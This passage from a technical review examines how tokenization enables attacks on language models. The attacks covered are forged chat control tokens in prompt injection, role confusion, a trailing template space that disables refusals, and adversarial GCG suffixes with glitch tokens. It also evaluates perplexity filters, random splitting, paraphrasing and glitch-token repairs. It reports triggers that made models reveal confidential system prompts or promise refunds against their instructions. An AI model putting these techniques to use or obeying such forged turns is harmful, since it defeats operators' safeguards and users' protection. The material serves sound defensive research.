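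Ordinary text takes more tokens, which could affect the model by itself. The researchers therefore built a control prompt that kept the control tokens but split some ordinary words further, so that both prompts had the same length. They measured the effect of the ID as

gap = success with control tokens at equal length − success with markers as ordinary text

The table shows success rates in percent for 400 cases in which the attacker wanted a harmful action. In the last column, plain words such as "System:" replace the markers.

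| Model | Control tokens, equal length | Marker as text | Plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 |

The gap was 8 points for Qwen3-8B and 58 to 60 for the other three. When the attacker wanted to steal data, the gap was close to zero for Qwen3-8B and 39 to 66 points for the others. The extra tokens had almost no effect by themselves. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of complete multi-step tasks, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for the 32B version.

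An earlier study by Deng and colleagues had concluded that the IDs made no difference. Splitting the markers into single characters lowered the probability of the targeted call in Qwen3-8B only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues reproduced this small change, but found that the same split cut the attack success rate by 54 percentage points. The near-100% probability was the wrong measure because it could stay high at the chosen point even if the model would not have reached that point by itself. Yang and colleagues' first experiment has a similar ceiling problem.

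The two newer studies found opposite effects of removing the control tokens from forged system turns in Llama-3.1-8B. The success rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9% in Yang and colleagues' test but fell from 97.8% to 39.7% in Zhan and colleagues'. The forged turn was in a user message in one test and in a tool result in the other, and the tasks and definitions of success also differed. Testing the same forged turn in both places would show whether its position explains the opposite results.

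### What gives a control token its effect

A control token's influence comes from the vector the model has learned for it. Zhan and colleagues tested this by changing only the input vector at each marker and leaving every token in place. In Llama, using a different control token's vector gave 96.1% success, compared with 98.2% for the correct one. Using the average of the vectors for the ordinary pieces that spell out the marker gave only 58.4%. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the marker's exact ID, but a blend of its pieces can't fully reproduce it.

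Control tokens occur at the boundaries of training conversations, so the model has many chances to learn that they introduce a new turn. Under-trained tokens, by contrast, have vectors that training has barely changed. Zhan and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-trained versions, measuring the score for the attacker's tool minus the score for the user's tool. Real control tokens favoured the attacker's tool in all three trained versions, but had almost no effect or the reverse effect in the base models. The size of the preference ranged from 0.33 in Seed-OSS-36B to 7.82 in Qwen3-1.7B.

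Qwen3-8B can also interpret text-only markers as a turn, apparently by reasoning about them. When the researchers turned off the model's written reasoning before it acted, the success rate of text-only markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. Real control tokens worked as well as before, so the gap between the two grew from 8 to 50 percentage points.

Zhan and colleagues also found that attackers who adapt to the removal of control tokens can regain most of the lost success.

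### Role confusion

A model might also judge who wrote a passage from the way it is written. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models do this even when the markers say otherwise. They measured it with probes, simple classifiers that predict the role of a token from the vector h inside the model at that point. For the user role,

userness of a token = P(user | h)

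In ordinary conversations, role and style are correlated, since users ask questions and tool results look like data. A probe trained on conversations could therefore learn the style instead of the marker. Ye and colleagues avoided this by putting the same passages of neutral web text inside the markers for five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). Only the markers differed between roles, so the probes had to learn the markers' effect.

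They then applied the probes to gpt-oss-20b as it processed a conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning scored 85% on the probe for that role with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the whole conversation was inside user markers. In 200 real conversations with each of four models, text written by users still scored 76% to 88% on userness after the researchers put it inside tool markers, and its score for the tool role never exceeded 20%.

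The scores also predicted whether attacks would work. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages that all contained the same hidden instruction to upload a private file. They varied only the words that introduced the instruction, and some introductions claimed that the text came from the user. In 1,000 attempts, the success rate was 2% in the group with the lowest userness and 70% in the group with the highest. This correlation doesn't prove that the model complied because it mistook the instruction for the user's, since an introduction could also make the instruction more persuasive in ways the probe doesn't measure. But the correlation remained after the researchers controlled for the role each introduction claimed.

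In another test, they changed the style directly. Text imitating a model's reasoning had weakened refusals, but rewriting the same argument in a different style lowered the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%.

These results fit Yang and colleagues' finding that text shaped like a turn boundary is often enough. They are harder to reconcile with Zhan and colleagues' gaps of about 60 points, though the choice of models may explain part of the difference. Ye and colleagues probed two gpt-oss models, Nemotron-3 and a Qwen3 model. Of these families, Zhan and colleagues tested only Qwen3, where they also found that the text matters more than the ID. Their large gaps came from Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS, which Ye and colleagues did not probe.

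The experiments also tested different things. Ye and colleagues compared the influence of a passage's style with that of the real markers around it, whereas Zhan and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed the encoding of a forged marker right before it. A model could respond strongly to a new control token and still be influenced by the style of the text that follows. Ye and colleagues' conclusion that role boundaries disappear inside the model is therefore too general. Style can override a marker in the models they probed, but in several others a real control token adds a great deal to the effect of the text alone.

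### A space at the end of the template

Someone who can edit the chat template doesn't need to forge a marker, because a single common character in the wrong place can have a large effect. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) discovered this by accident in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*. They added a space after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where the model normally begins its reply. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that the models did not refuse.

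| Model | Normal template | Space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3 | 100 |
| Guanaco-7B | 36 | 100 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 21 | 58 |
| Falcon-7B | 73 | 84 |
| MPT-7B | 15 | 21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 |

Lin and colleagues count the attack as successful on six of the eight models, but the evidence is strong for only four. Falcon already complied with most requests, and the difference of six requests in MPT could be chance. The attack also affected larger models, raising the rate from 1% to 72% in Vicuna-13B and from 12% to 93% in Guanaco-13B. The researchers counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as harmful. They checked 80 replies by hand, and this method had classified 74 of them correctly.

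The space barely affected the model's abilities. Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 38.7% to 36.3%.

A lone space is an unusual token because tokenizers normally attach spaces to the words that follow. When Lin and colleagues tokenized 10,000 samples of web text, they found that a separate space token most often came before a number. They suggest that the added space prompts the model to start a numbered list, which makes a refusal less likely. Their models' replies partly support this, since many began with a number after the space was added and none did under the normal template.

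The list explanation can't be complete, because many other punctuation marks and single letters also weakened refusals, sometimes just as much, and those characters don't generally introduce numbers. A simpler explanation would be that these models learned to refuse from one exact position, immediately after the template, and that an unexpected token there disrupts what they learned.

The behaviour of Llama 2 fits both explanations. It begins every reply with a space token, so an added space is not unusual. To test whether this protects a model, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 examples, adding a space at the start for one copy. Under the space attack, the copy trained with the space complied with 23% of harmful requests and the other with 99%. The copy trained with the space remained vulnerable to other punctuation marks, as expected if it had learned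 to handle only one unfamiliar start. Llama 2's chat models also had preference training for safety, which Meade and colleagues associated with resistance to suffixes found by search.

Lin and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why the last token can matter so much. The model predicts the next token from the final position, and an added token puts a new vector, s, there. In a simplified form of the attention formula given earlier, this position gives an earlier vector x a weight proportional to exp(s · Hx), where H is a fixed matrix. Suppose that refusal depends on a set of vectors with fewer members than s has entries. Then there is a direction b for which b · Hx is zero for every vector x in the set. If s = αb, exp(s · Hx) is 1 for those vectors, however large α is. The same term for the added token itself is exp(α² b · Hb), which grows without limit as α increases if H is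 positive definite (which makes b · Hb positive). When α is large, the attention head therefore gives almost no weight to the vectors on which refusal depends.

The argument shows that one well-chosen vector could make a model overlook part of a request, but not that a space has this effect, because a space's embedding is fixed and the proof assumes s can be any vector.

The same space works on many requests, so it acts as a universal trigger only one token long. But it has to come after the template's final marker, where an attacker who controls only the user's message can't put it. When Lin and colleagues put the space at the end of the user's message instead, Vicuna complied with 3% of requests, the same as with no space. An attacker could add the space by altering a shared template file, or a developer could leave one there by mistake.

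## Do adversarial suffixes exploit the tokenizer?

A search for adversarial suffixes can try almost any token in the vocabulary, so it could find a tokenizer's weak points even if the person running it knows nothing about them. Such searches may succeed because the suffixes rely on under-trained tokens, whose vectors put the model in a state that refusal training never covered. The suffixes may instead consist of ordinary tokens that together redirect the model's processing away from the request, or both mechanisms may contribute. Unfamiliar splits of text into tokens are a less likely cause, since GCG discards most candidates that would change when decoded to text and tokenized again.

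Some universal triggers don't need under-trained tokens. The word "nobody" and the extra space in a chat template each worked as a single ordinary token. But "nobody" fooled a classifier and the extra space was accidental, so neither shows whether suffixes that a program finds by searching against a chat model need under-trained tokens.

### Which tokens the searches choose

The main evidence for the first explanation comes from Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, although their aim was to show that triggers found by search can do much more than weaken refusals. They used GCG, mostly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with additional examples from larger Llama 2 models, Vicuna, InternLM and others. Their triggers made a model repeat its confidential system prompt, swear, state false facts, return a chosen web address, promise a refund against its instructions,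 or end the conversation immediately. One 64-token trigger raised the average reply length from 128 tokens to 6,019.

They then counted how often each token occurred in all these triggers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, some tokens appeared again and again.

| Recurring tokens | Role suggested by Geiping and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Brackets and other punctuation | Make the input look like code, or blur the boundary between turns |
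| A piece of the written marker that separates turns | Makes the input look like a turn boundary |
| "cdnjs", the name of a site that hosts code for web pages | Makes the model more likely to follow the request |
| "Mediabestanden", "oreferrer", "springframework", "WorldCat", "Webachiv" | Glitch tokens that apparently help to bypass the intended behaviour |

Many triggers leave a bracket or quotation mark open. The model produces the unintended output, then closes the bracket or quotation, and often behaves normally afterwards. Geiping and colleagues conclude that the model is continuing the user's text as if it were its own. This resembles the effect of forged turn markers, which also worked on many models when entered as ordinary text.

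Glitch tokens play only a small part in the paper's conclusion. Geiping and colleagues list the use of these tokens among the new behaviours their searches discovered, but describe the model's tendency to treat input as code as the broadest mechanism. They see no evidence that any of these strategies is necessary. They attribute the glitch tokens to poor oversight of the tokenizer's construction, and say an audit could have prevented them.

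Suffixes for other models look similar. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that 100 runs of GCG on Qwen 1.8B Chat produced one suffix that worked on a wide range of requests. The suffix mixes English and German words with brackets and pieces of code, and contains none of the five glitch tokens on the Llama 2 list.

### Why frequency does not prove a cause

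Geiping and colleagues recognised the glitch tokens by their likely origin in repetitive web pages, but this doesn't measure how much training the tokens received. WorldCat is a large library catalogue and the Spring Framework is a popular tool for Java programmers, so both names could be common in the training data. Land and Bartolo also found few under-trained tokens in the base version of the same model.

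A token can also end up in a suffix without contributing much. *Mask-GCG* (2025) describes a method that learns which tokens in a suffix matter. About 83% of the tokens had a high impact, and the method could remove 7.5% of the suffix without lowering the success rate. In a suffix of 20 tokens, three or four would have little effect. This can't easily explain why the same unusual tokens recur in many separate searches, but it means that finding one in a successful suffix is only weak evidence that it helped the attack.

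The way GCG chooses its candidates raises another doubt. It ranks a possible replacement by e' · g, where e' is the token's embedding and g is the gradient. The size of this product is limited by the length of the embedding:

|e' · g| ≤ |e'| |g|

In models with separate input and output matrices, such as Llama 2, the embeddings of unused tokens tend to be short. If a token's embedding has a tenth of the usual length, the largest estimate GCG can give it is also a tenth of the usual maximum, so the token would rarely be among the 256 shortlisted out of 32,000. GCG should therefore tend to overlook the most under-trained tokens, including any that would make good triggers. The recurring tokens probably received at least some training, and measuring the length of their embeddings would be an easy check.

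### Searches that exclude the listed tokens

Geiping and colleagues also ran searches that could use only part of the vocabulary. All five glitch tokens on their list are written in Latin letters, so three of these searches excluded them. The table shows how much of the system prompt Llama-2-7B-Chat repeated in its reply to individual triggers.

| Tokens allowed | Number of tokens | Success (%) |
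|---|---|---|
| ASCII (basic English characters) | 25,420 | 69.1 and 72.9 |
| Non-Latin | 6,090 | 82.3 |
| Non-alphabetic | 1,582 | 80.2 |
| Chinese characters | 700 | 63.3 |

Triggers found without glitch tokens worked about as well as those from searches that allowed them. Searches that excluded brackets and other code tokens, or allowed only English words, were less successful. For this task, code-like punctuation evidently mattered more than glitch tokens.

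The refund attacks gave a different result. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, triggers made of ASCII tokens or words succeeded at least 90% of the time, but the one made of non-alphabetic tokens succeeded only 9.75%. Many of the successful refund triggers contain scrambled pieces of the desired reply, such as "glad" and "complete". A search limited to symbols can't use these pieces, which is a more likely reason for the low success rate than the loss of glitch tokens.

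These comparisons are too crude to isolate the effect of five tokens. Restricting a search to symbols removes about 95% of the vocabulary, and the remaining tokens may include unidentified under-trained ones. The percentages also describe single triggers rather than averages over repeated searches. Still, the system-prompt results are evidence against the idea that triggers depend on the glitch tokens in the list.

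### How a suffix acts inside the model

Experiments that interfere with a model while it processes a suffix support the second explanation. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each optimised on a single harmful request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

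Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention between different parts of the prompt in 1,000 successful attacks to find how the suffix influences the reply. The important connection ran from the suffix to the template tokens just after it, which end the user's turn and open the model's. Blocking it made almost every attack fail. The block still stopped most attacks when the researchers supplied the compliant opening of the reply themselves, so the suffix does more than produce that opening.

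They also tried the reverse in 300 pairs of prompts, copying the output of the attention heads at these template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one with the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, even though their text had not changed. The added space that weakened refusals in other models was at the end of this same part of the template.

To measure how strongly a suffix affects the last template token, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the vector that attention adds there, y, into the parts that come from the suffix, the request and the rest of the prompt. The suffix's dominance is

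dominance = (y_suffix · y) / |y|²

The scores of all the parts add up to 1. Suppose y is (3, 4), with (3, 3) coming from the suffix and (0, 1) from the request. The suffix then scores 21/25 = 0.84 and the request 4/25 = 0.16.

GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high on dominance as other added text, including handwritten instructions to comply. As the suffixes' influence grew in the later layers, the request's influence almost disappeared. Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest. The trend held among only the prompts that the model had refused, so high dominance isn't simply a by-product of success.

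A correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the variation between suffixes unexplained, but changing the suffix's dominance also changed the success rate. Adding a reward for attention to the suffix to a search that already rewarded a compliant opening raised the average suffix's success rate on Gemma from 11.2% to 20.9% of requests. Weakening the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's message to the template tokens cut the success rate on Gemma from 60% to 9%. Two other models gave results in the same direction, but most of the detailed analysis covers only Gemma-2-2B.

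### Redirecting attention directly

Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, skipped the compliant opening and searched for tokens that draw attention away from the system prompt. They put five such tokens before the request. Because attention weights add up to 1, new tokens necessarily take weight from the old ones. If Z is the sum of the exponentials in the attention formula over the original positions, and Zₐ is the same sum over the added ones, then

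new weight = old weight × Z / (Z + Zₐ)

If Zₐ is three times Z, every original position keeps a quarter of its weight.

In 200 tests per model, the attack turned a refusal into compliance in 36% of cases with Mistral-7B and 30% with Llama-3-8B, but only 1% with Gemma-2-9B. Srivastava and Panda then switched off up to 20 of the attention heads that focused most on the system prompt, without adding any tokens. This removed at most one of the 39 to 50 refusals per model. They conclude that the rest of the network can compensate for a missing head, but not for a head that passes on misleading information.

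A simpler reading of the ablation result is that these heads may not matter much for refusal, and that the five tokens may work mainly by another route, since they affect every later part of the model. A comparison on ten requests gives this some support. In Mistral, a search for compliance that ignored attention changed four refusals and reduced attention to the system prompt by 42%. The attention-based search also changed four, though it reduced attention by 83%. In Llama 3, however, only the attention-based search changed any refusals.

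The success rates may also be too high, because Srivastava and Panda counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as compliant. A meaningless reply would therefore count as a success, although they say that their method can't inflate the results.

The example tokens for Llama 3 include fragments of Cyrillic and Arabic words and a name from C# code, some of which could be poorly trained. Three of the five examples for Mistral are common English words, and the attack was most successful on that model. Srivastava and Panda attribute the effect to how strongly the tokens attract attention, but they don't measure how often the tokens occurred in training.

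This gap matters because the first two explanations could both be true. Under-trained tokens might work by attracting attention, and Zhang and colleagues found unusually high attention weights for glitch tokens in one Qwen model. The attention experiments show where a suffix has its effect, and the large effects Ben-Tov and colleagues found are good evidence that redirecting attention is important. But these experiments can't show whether unusual tokens are needed to redirect it.

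### Do shared tokens explain transfer?

If suffixes exploited the quirks of one vocabulary, they should transfer best to models that split the text in the same way. Nurlanov and colleagues compared the tokenizers of six models to see whether this could explain the transfer of their own suffixes. They define the overlap from vocabulary A to vocabulary B as

overlap = number of tokens in both A and B / number of tokens in A

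Vocabulary overlap depends on the direction of comparison. Qwen's vocabulary contains 99% of the tokens used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but their vocabulary contains only 66% of Qwen's tokens. The overlap averaged 49.0% over all pairs and directions.

Nurlanov and colleagues split each suffix with every tokenizer and measured how much the resulting tokens overlapped. The overlap averaged 84.0% for suffixes optimised on several models. They interpret this as a sign that the search had found patterns shared by different vocabularies.

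The 49.0% is a poor baseline for that claim. It gives every vocabulary entry equal weight, including rare words and other scripts, whereas the suffixes are mostly common words and punctuation that most vocabularies share. Suffixes optimised on a single model are a better comparison, and their average was 81.1%. Most of the 2.9-point difference comes from Baichuan2, which wasn't involved in the transfer tests. Without it, the averages are about 89% and 88%.

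Token overlap also doesn't predict which suffixes transfer. Qwen's and Llama 3's tokenizers split the suffixes almost exactly as OpenAI's does, while the overlap from Llama 2's tokens to OpenAI's is about 86%. Vicuna uses the same tokenizer as Llama 2. The table shows how often suffixes built on each model worked on two OpenAI models.

| Built on | Overlap with OpenAI's tokens (%) | Success on GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | Success on GPT-4 Turbo (%) |
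|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 100 | 70.7 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 51.2 | 14.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86 | 68.3 | 14.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 86 | 51.2 | 9.8 |

At each level of overlap, one model's suffixes did well on GPT-3.5 and the other's did much worse. The rates for GPT-4 are too close to compare. All the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 41 requests, so the gap between 9.8% and 14.6% is only two requests.

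Nurlanov and colleagues call optimisation across different tokenizers the key driver of transfer. Some of their results fit this. Suffixes built on Llama 2 and Qwen together worked on Gemini Pro in 46.3% of cases, compared with 34.1% for suffixes built on Llama 2 and Vicuna, which share a tokenizer. But Qwen also differs from Llama 2 in its training data and design, so the tokenizer may not be the reason. Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 in a group of three models raised success on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0%, but lowered it on GPT-3.5 from 82.9% to 61.0%.

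Suffix length also affects transfer. Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the model they were built for, while those of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to other models. Nurlanov and colleagues suggest that longer suffixes overfit to the original model's attention patterns or tokenization. If tokenization is part of the reason, it limits transfer rather than causing it. They say it is still an open question why some changes to a suffix generalise better than others.

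Other researchers try to explain transfer through the model's internal vectors. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found that adding a particular direction to these vectors makes a model refuse harmless requests, while removing it suppresses refusals of harmful ones. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that a suffix is more likely to transfer if it pushes the vectors strongly against this refusal direction or far in a direction perpendicular to it. It also proposes that transfer is less likely for requests whose vectors already point strongly towards refusal. None of these hypotheses involves the tokenizer, and they could explain how the same text affects two models that receive it as different tokens.

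### The test that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would repeat a suffix search with under-trained tokens removed from the candidates. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, a researcher could rank the vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's indicators and exclude the 640 tokens (2%) that look least trained. A second set of searches would exclude 640 randomly chosen well-trained tokens, and a third would exclude nothing. All three sets would use the same requests and number of steps.

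If suffixes depend on under-trained tokens, the success rate should fall sharply in the first set of searches only. If ordinary tokens are enough, all three rates should be similar. A smaller fall in the first set would suggest that both kinds of token contribute. The search might find substitutes for the missing tokens, so a second experiment should replace each under-trained token in a finished suffix with an ordinary one and measure the change.

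No one appears to have published a run of this test. The closest work is *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024), which restricted searches to fairly common pairs of adjacent tokens. It counted pairs in Dolma, a large open collection of text, using Llama 2's tokenizer, and rejected any suffix containing eight consecutive tokens whose pairs were too rare on average. The limit was loose enough to accept 99.9% of ordinary text.

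They applied this filter to GCG and to a random search that places its suffix inside a long handwritten prompt. The table gives the percentage of 300 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Model | GCG | GCG with filter | Random search | Random search with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 36 | 24 | 82 | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 7 | 97 | 96 |
| Average of ten models | 28 | 24 | 89 | 82 |

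The random search is the more informative of the two because Boreiko and colleagues also limited its replacements to the 100,000 most common token pairs. A pair can't occur more often than either of its tokens, so this limit excludes nearly every token that is rare in Dolma. The attack still kept about three quarters of its success on Llama-2-7B and almost all of it on Llama-3.1-8B, which is the best available evidence that attacks of this kind can succeed without under-trained tokens.

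This evidence isn't conclusive, because the handwritten prompt may account for much of the success. A token that is rare in Dolma may also have been common in a model's own training data, or the reverse. The filter doesn't target the rare tokens of models with other tokenizers. The filtered version of GCG has no handwritten prompt, but it can still use a rare token if the token pairs around it are common enough.

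The drop in success under the filter doesn't necessarily mean that the attacks relied on under-trained tokens either. Without the filter, the random search on Llama-2-7B relied heavily on token pairs that never occur in Dolma. Two well-trained tokens can form such a pair, as in Jang and colleagues' improbable bigrams. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the limit so that only 95% of ordinary text passed, the random search struggled to exceed 25% success on Llama-2-7B. Rarity therefore seems to help these attacks, at least on that model, but a pair-based filter can't distinguish a rare token from a rare combination of common ones.

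## Defences and repairs

Re-encoding text restores its canonical split, encoding it without recognising control-token names keeps forged control tokens out, and Unicode normalisation merges some variant characters. An adversarial suffix made of ordinary, canonically split tokens usually gets through all three. To stop it, a defence has to detect that the text is unusual or alter it before the model processes it. Glitch tokens are easier to handle because developers can list them in advance and repair them.

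### Filtering improbable text

A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a prompt is. For a prompt with tokens x₁ to xₙ,

log perplexity = − (1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

The filter rejects the prompt if its perplexity exceeds a threshold. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

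Suppose a model gives each token of an ordinary request a probability of 1/4 and each token of a suffix a probability of 1/4,096. The filter can calculate the perplexity of the whole prompt, or split the prompt into ten-token chunks and use the highest chunk perplexity.

| Prompt | Whole prompt | Highest chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ordinary tokens | 4 | 4 |
| 10 ordinary tokens and 10 suffix tokens | 128 | 4,096 |
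| 90 ordinary tokens and 10 suffix tokens | 8 | 4,096 |

A long request almost hides the suffix from the first version of the filter, but not from the second.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both the whole-prompt and chunked filters on GCG suffixes with five open models of about 7 billion parameters. They set the threshold just high enough to let through every AdvBench request without a suffix. At most 1% of the requests with a suffix passed the whole-prompt filter, and none passed the chunked one.

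The filters also rejected many harmless instructions, an average of 6.3% when checking whole prompts and 8.9% when checking chunks. With Guanaco, the chunked filter rejected about 16%. Attacks are rare, so most flagged prompts will be harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 contains a suffix, a filter that catches every suffix and wrongly rejects 8.9% of other prompts will flag about 90 prompts per 1,000, only one of which is an attack. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest sending flagged prompts to a further check instead of discarding them.

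They also found that attackers who knew about the filter could get some suffixes past it, but doing so usually weakened the attack. That result depends on the search methods of 2023. In later tests by Boreiko and colleagues, a stronger attack kept most of its success against a filter based on pairs of tokens.

Perplexity filters are poorly suited to detecting triggers made of plausible text, such as the word "nobody" or a natural-sounding phrase. They should flag many under-trained tokens, since a model gives these almost no probability, but they would then also tend to reject harmless prompts that contain such a token in a username or product code.

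### Splitting the text at random

BPE-dropout, the random skipping of merges that some developers use in training, can also serve as a defence when a model is in use. The model then probably won't receive the exact tokens that the search chose. In the toy tokenizer, "then" needs three merges, each of which depends on the one before. If the tokenizer skips each merge with a probability of 0.4 and doesn't try it again, the word comes out as follows:

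| Split | Probability |
|---|---|
| then | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 |
| t + hen | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 |
| t + h + en | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240 |
| t + h + e + n | 0.400 |

This disrupts a suffix, but it also gives the model non-canonical text, which can weaken refusals. Jain and colleagues measured both effects. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded with the normal split and with a dropout rate of 0.4.

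| Model | Suffix, normal split | Suffix, random split | No suffix, normal split | No suffix, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 52 | 6 | 11 |
| Guanaco-7B | 95 | 52 | 31 | 33 |
| Falcon-7B | 70 | 78 | 78 | 73 |

Random splitting made the suffixes much less effective on Vicuna and Guanaco, the two models they were built for. It also made both models slightly more likely to comply with plain harmful requests. Falcon complied with most requests anyway, so its results are weak evidence about refusals. Jain and colleagues conclude that these models had learned to refuse properly tokenized requests but not disrupted ones. Geh and colleagues later argued the same for newer models.

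Whether the defence helps overall depends on how many harmful requests come with a suffix. If this share is q, Vicuna's success rates are

normal split: 0.79q + 0.06(1 − q)

random split: 0.52q + 0.11(1 − q)

The second rate is lower only if q is above about 16%. For Guanaco, the break-even point is about 4%. These figures are rough because the increases on plain requests are small and could partly be due to chance. Still, applying random splits to every prompt could do more harm than good if most people who send harmful requests don't use suffixes.

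The defence also lowered the quality of ordinary replies. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with reference replies, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. An attack designed to survive random splitting did no better than the original suffixes on these two models, but the test was lenient because the search had run without dropout.

Paraphrasing avoids the problem of non-canonical text. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite each prompt, which usually removed the suffix and left ordinary text. The attack success rate fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna, the same as without a suffix, and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, close to the 31% without one. Paraphrasing also lowered the models' AlpacaEval performance by about 10% to 15%, and it requires an extra model run for every prompt. Jain and colleagues showed that it can fail if the attacker has the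 paraphrasing model's weights.

All these experiments used models from 2023. Zheng and colleagues found that newer models handle random splits better, so the loss of quality may now be smaller. But better comprehension doesn't guarantee better refusals, so a developer would need to measure both before using this defence.

### Repairing glitch tokens inside the model

Random splitting changes most of a prompt to disrupt a few tokens. A developer who already knows which tokens cause problems can fix them without changing the rest of the text. Three methods do this by changing what happens inside the model.

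GlitchProber, by Zhang and colleagues, corrects the model's MLP values while the model processes a glitch token. It first finds the entries that are high for more than 99% of a sample of normal tokens and those that are low for all of them. For a glitch token, it adds a constant to the entries that should be high and divides those that should be low by another constant. It derives both constants from the average difference between normal and glitch tokens. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it adjusts layers 19 to 28. Changing layers even closer to the output made the repair less effective.

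Zhang and colleagues report that this repaired 50.06% of glitch tokens in five models, compared with 36.79% when they used the same constants for every model. The repair also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 45.3% to 41.7%. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 3,000 examples to repeat glitch tokens lowered its accuracy much further, to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

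GlitchEdit changes the token's embedding instead. According to Tang and colleagues, it blends the embedding with those of one to ten nearby normal tokens, trying different proportions, and keeps a blend only if the model then behaves correctly. The method needs no training, and the edited model runs as fast as before. It is not obvious how blending in other tokens' embeddings could supply the spelling of an under-trained token. The method may work best for tokens whose neighbours are related words, as is probably the case for many of the better-trained glitch tokens.

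Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, add a small trainable adapter to the MLP and switch it on only when the prompt contains a known glitch token. If W is one of the MLP's weight matrices, the model uses

W' = W + λ × (α/r) × AB

where A and B are narrow matrices, r is the number of columns in A, and α is a scaling factor. The gate λ is 1 if the prompt contains a glitch token and 0 otherwise. Fan and colleagues set both r and α to 4. In Llama-2-7B, W has 4,096 × 11,008 entries, about 45 million, while A and B together have only 60,416. Training changes A and B and leaves W as it was.

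Fan and colleagues report an average repair rate of 86.88% on the repetition task. But they trained the adapter on the same kind of prompt they used to find the glitch tokens, paired with the correct answers, and don't describe a separate set of test tokens. Testing on the training tokens is reasonable, because a repair only has to work for a known list. Using the same wording makes the test too easy, though, since the adapter may learn to answer that prompt without helping much in other contexts.

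The paper calls the repair "lossless" because the gate stays closed when a prompt has no glitch tokens. On average, benchmark scores hardly changed, but Gemma-2b lost 1.7 points on school mathematics and gained 2.1 on MMLU. Neither score should have changed if the gate had stayed closed and the test conditions were identical. Fan and colleagues count 29,831 glitch tokens in this model, more than a tenth of its vocabulary, so ordinary prompts may open the gate quite often. The adapter also slowed Llama 2 by about 5%, from 66.3 to 62.8 tokens per second.

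### Why deleting merge rules backfires

Many glitch tokens cause less trouble when split, so a developer might delete the merge rules that create them. Tang and colleagues tried this before developing *GlitchPatch*. For every glitch token in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B, they deleted the last merge rule, encoded the whole vocabulary again, and repeated their tests of repetition, spelling and length.

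| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens fixed (%) | 36.82 | 40.73 |
| Normal tokens broken (%) | 9.73 | 6.48 |
| Glitch rate before (%) | 17.17 | 11.86 |
| Glitch rate after (%) | 18.91 | 12.74 |

The models had more glitch tokens after the change than before. In Llama, the change fixed 36.82% of glitch tokens (about 8,100) but broke 9.73% of normal tokens (about 10,300), which are nearly five times as numerous.

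The damage occurs because BPE builds longer tokens from shorter ones. Qwen's tokenizer forms the glitch token "rastructure" on the way to the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the merge rule for "rastructure", it can't build "Infrastructure" and cuts the word into three pieces. The model then fails the tests on a word it had handled correctly.

Deleting more merge rules to break the glitch tokens into smaller pieces did not consistently help. When Tang and colleagues removed a second level of merges, Llama's fix rate fell from 36.82% to 33.14%, then rose to 37.84% with a third. Qwen's rose to 44.23% with the second level, then fell to 38.61% with the third. The damage to normal tokens increased with each level in both models.

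### Replacing only the final IDs

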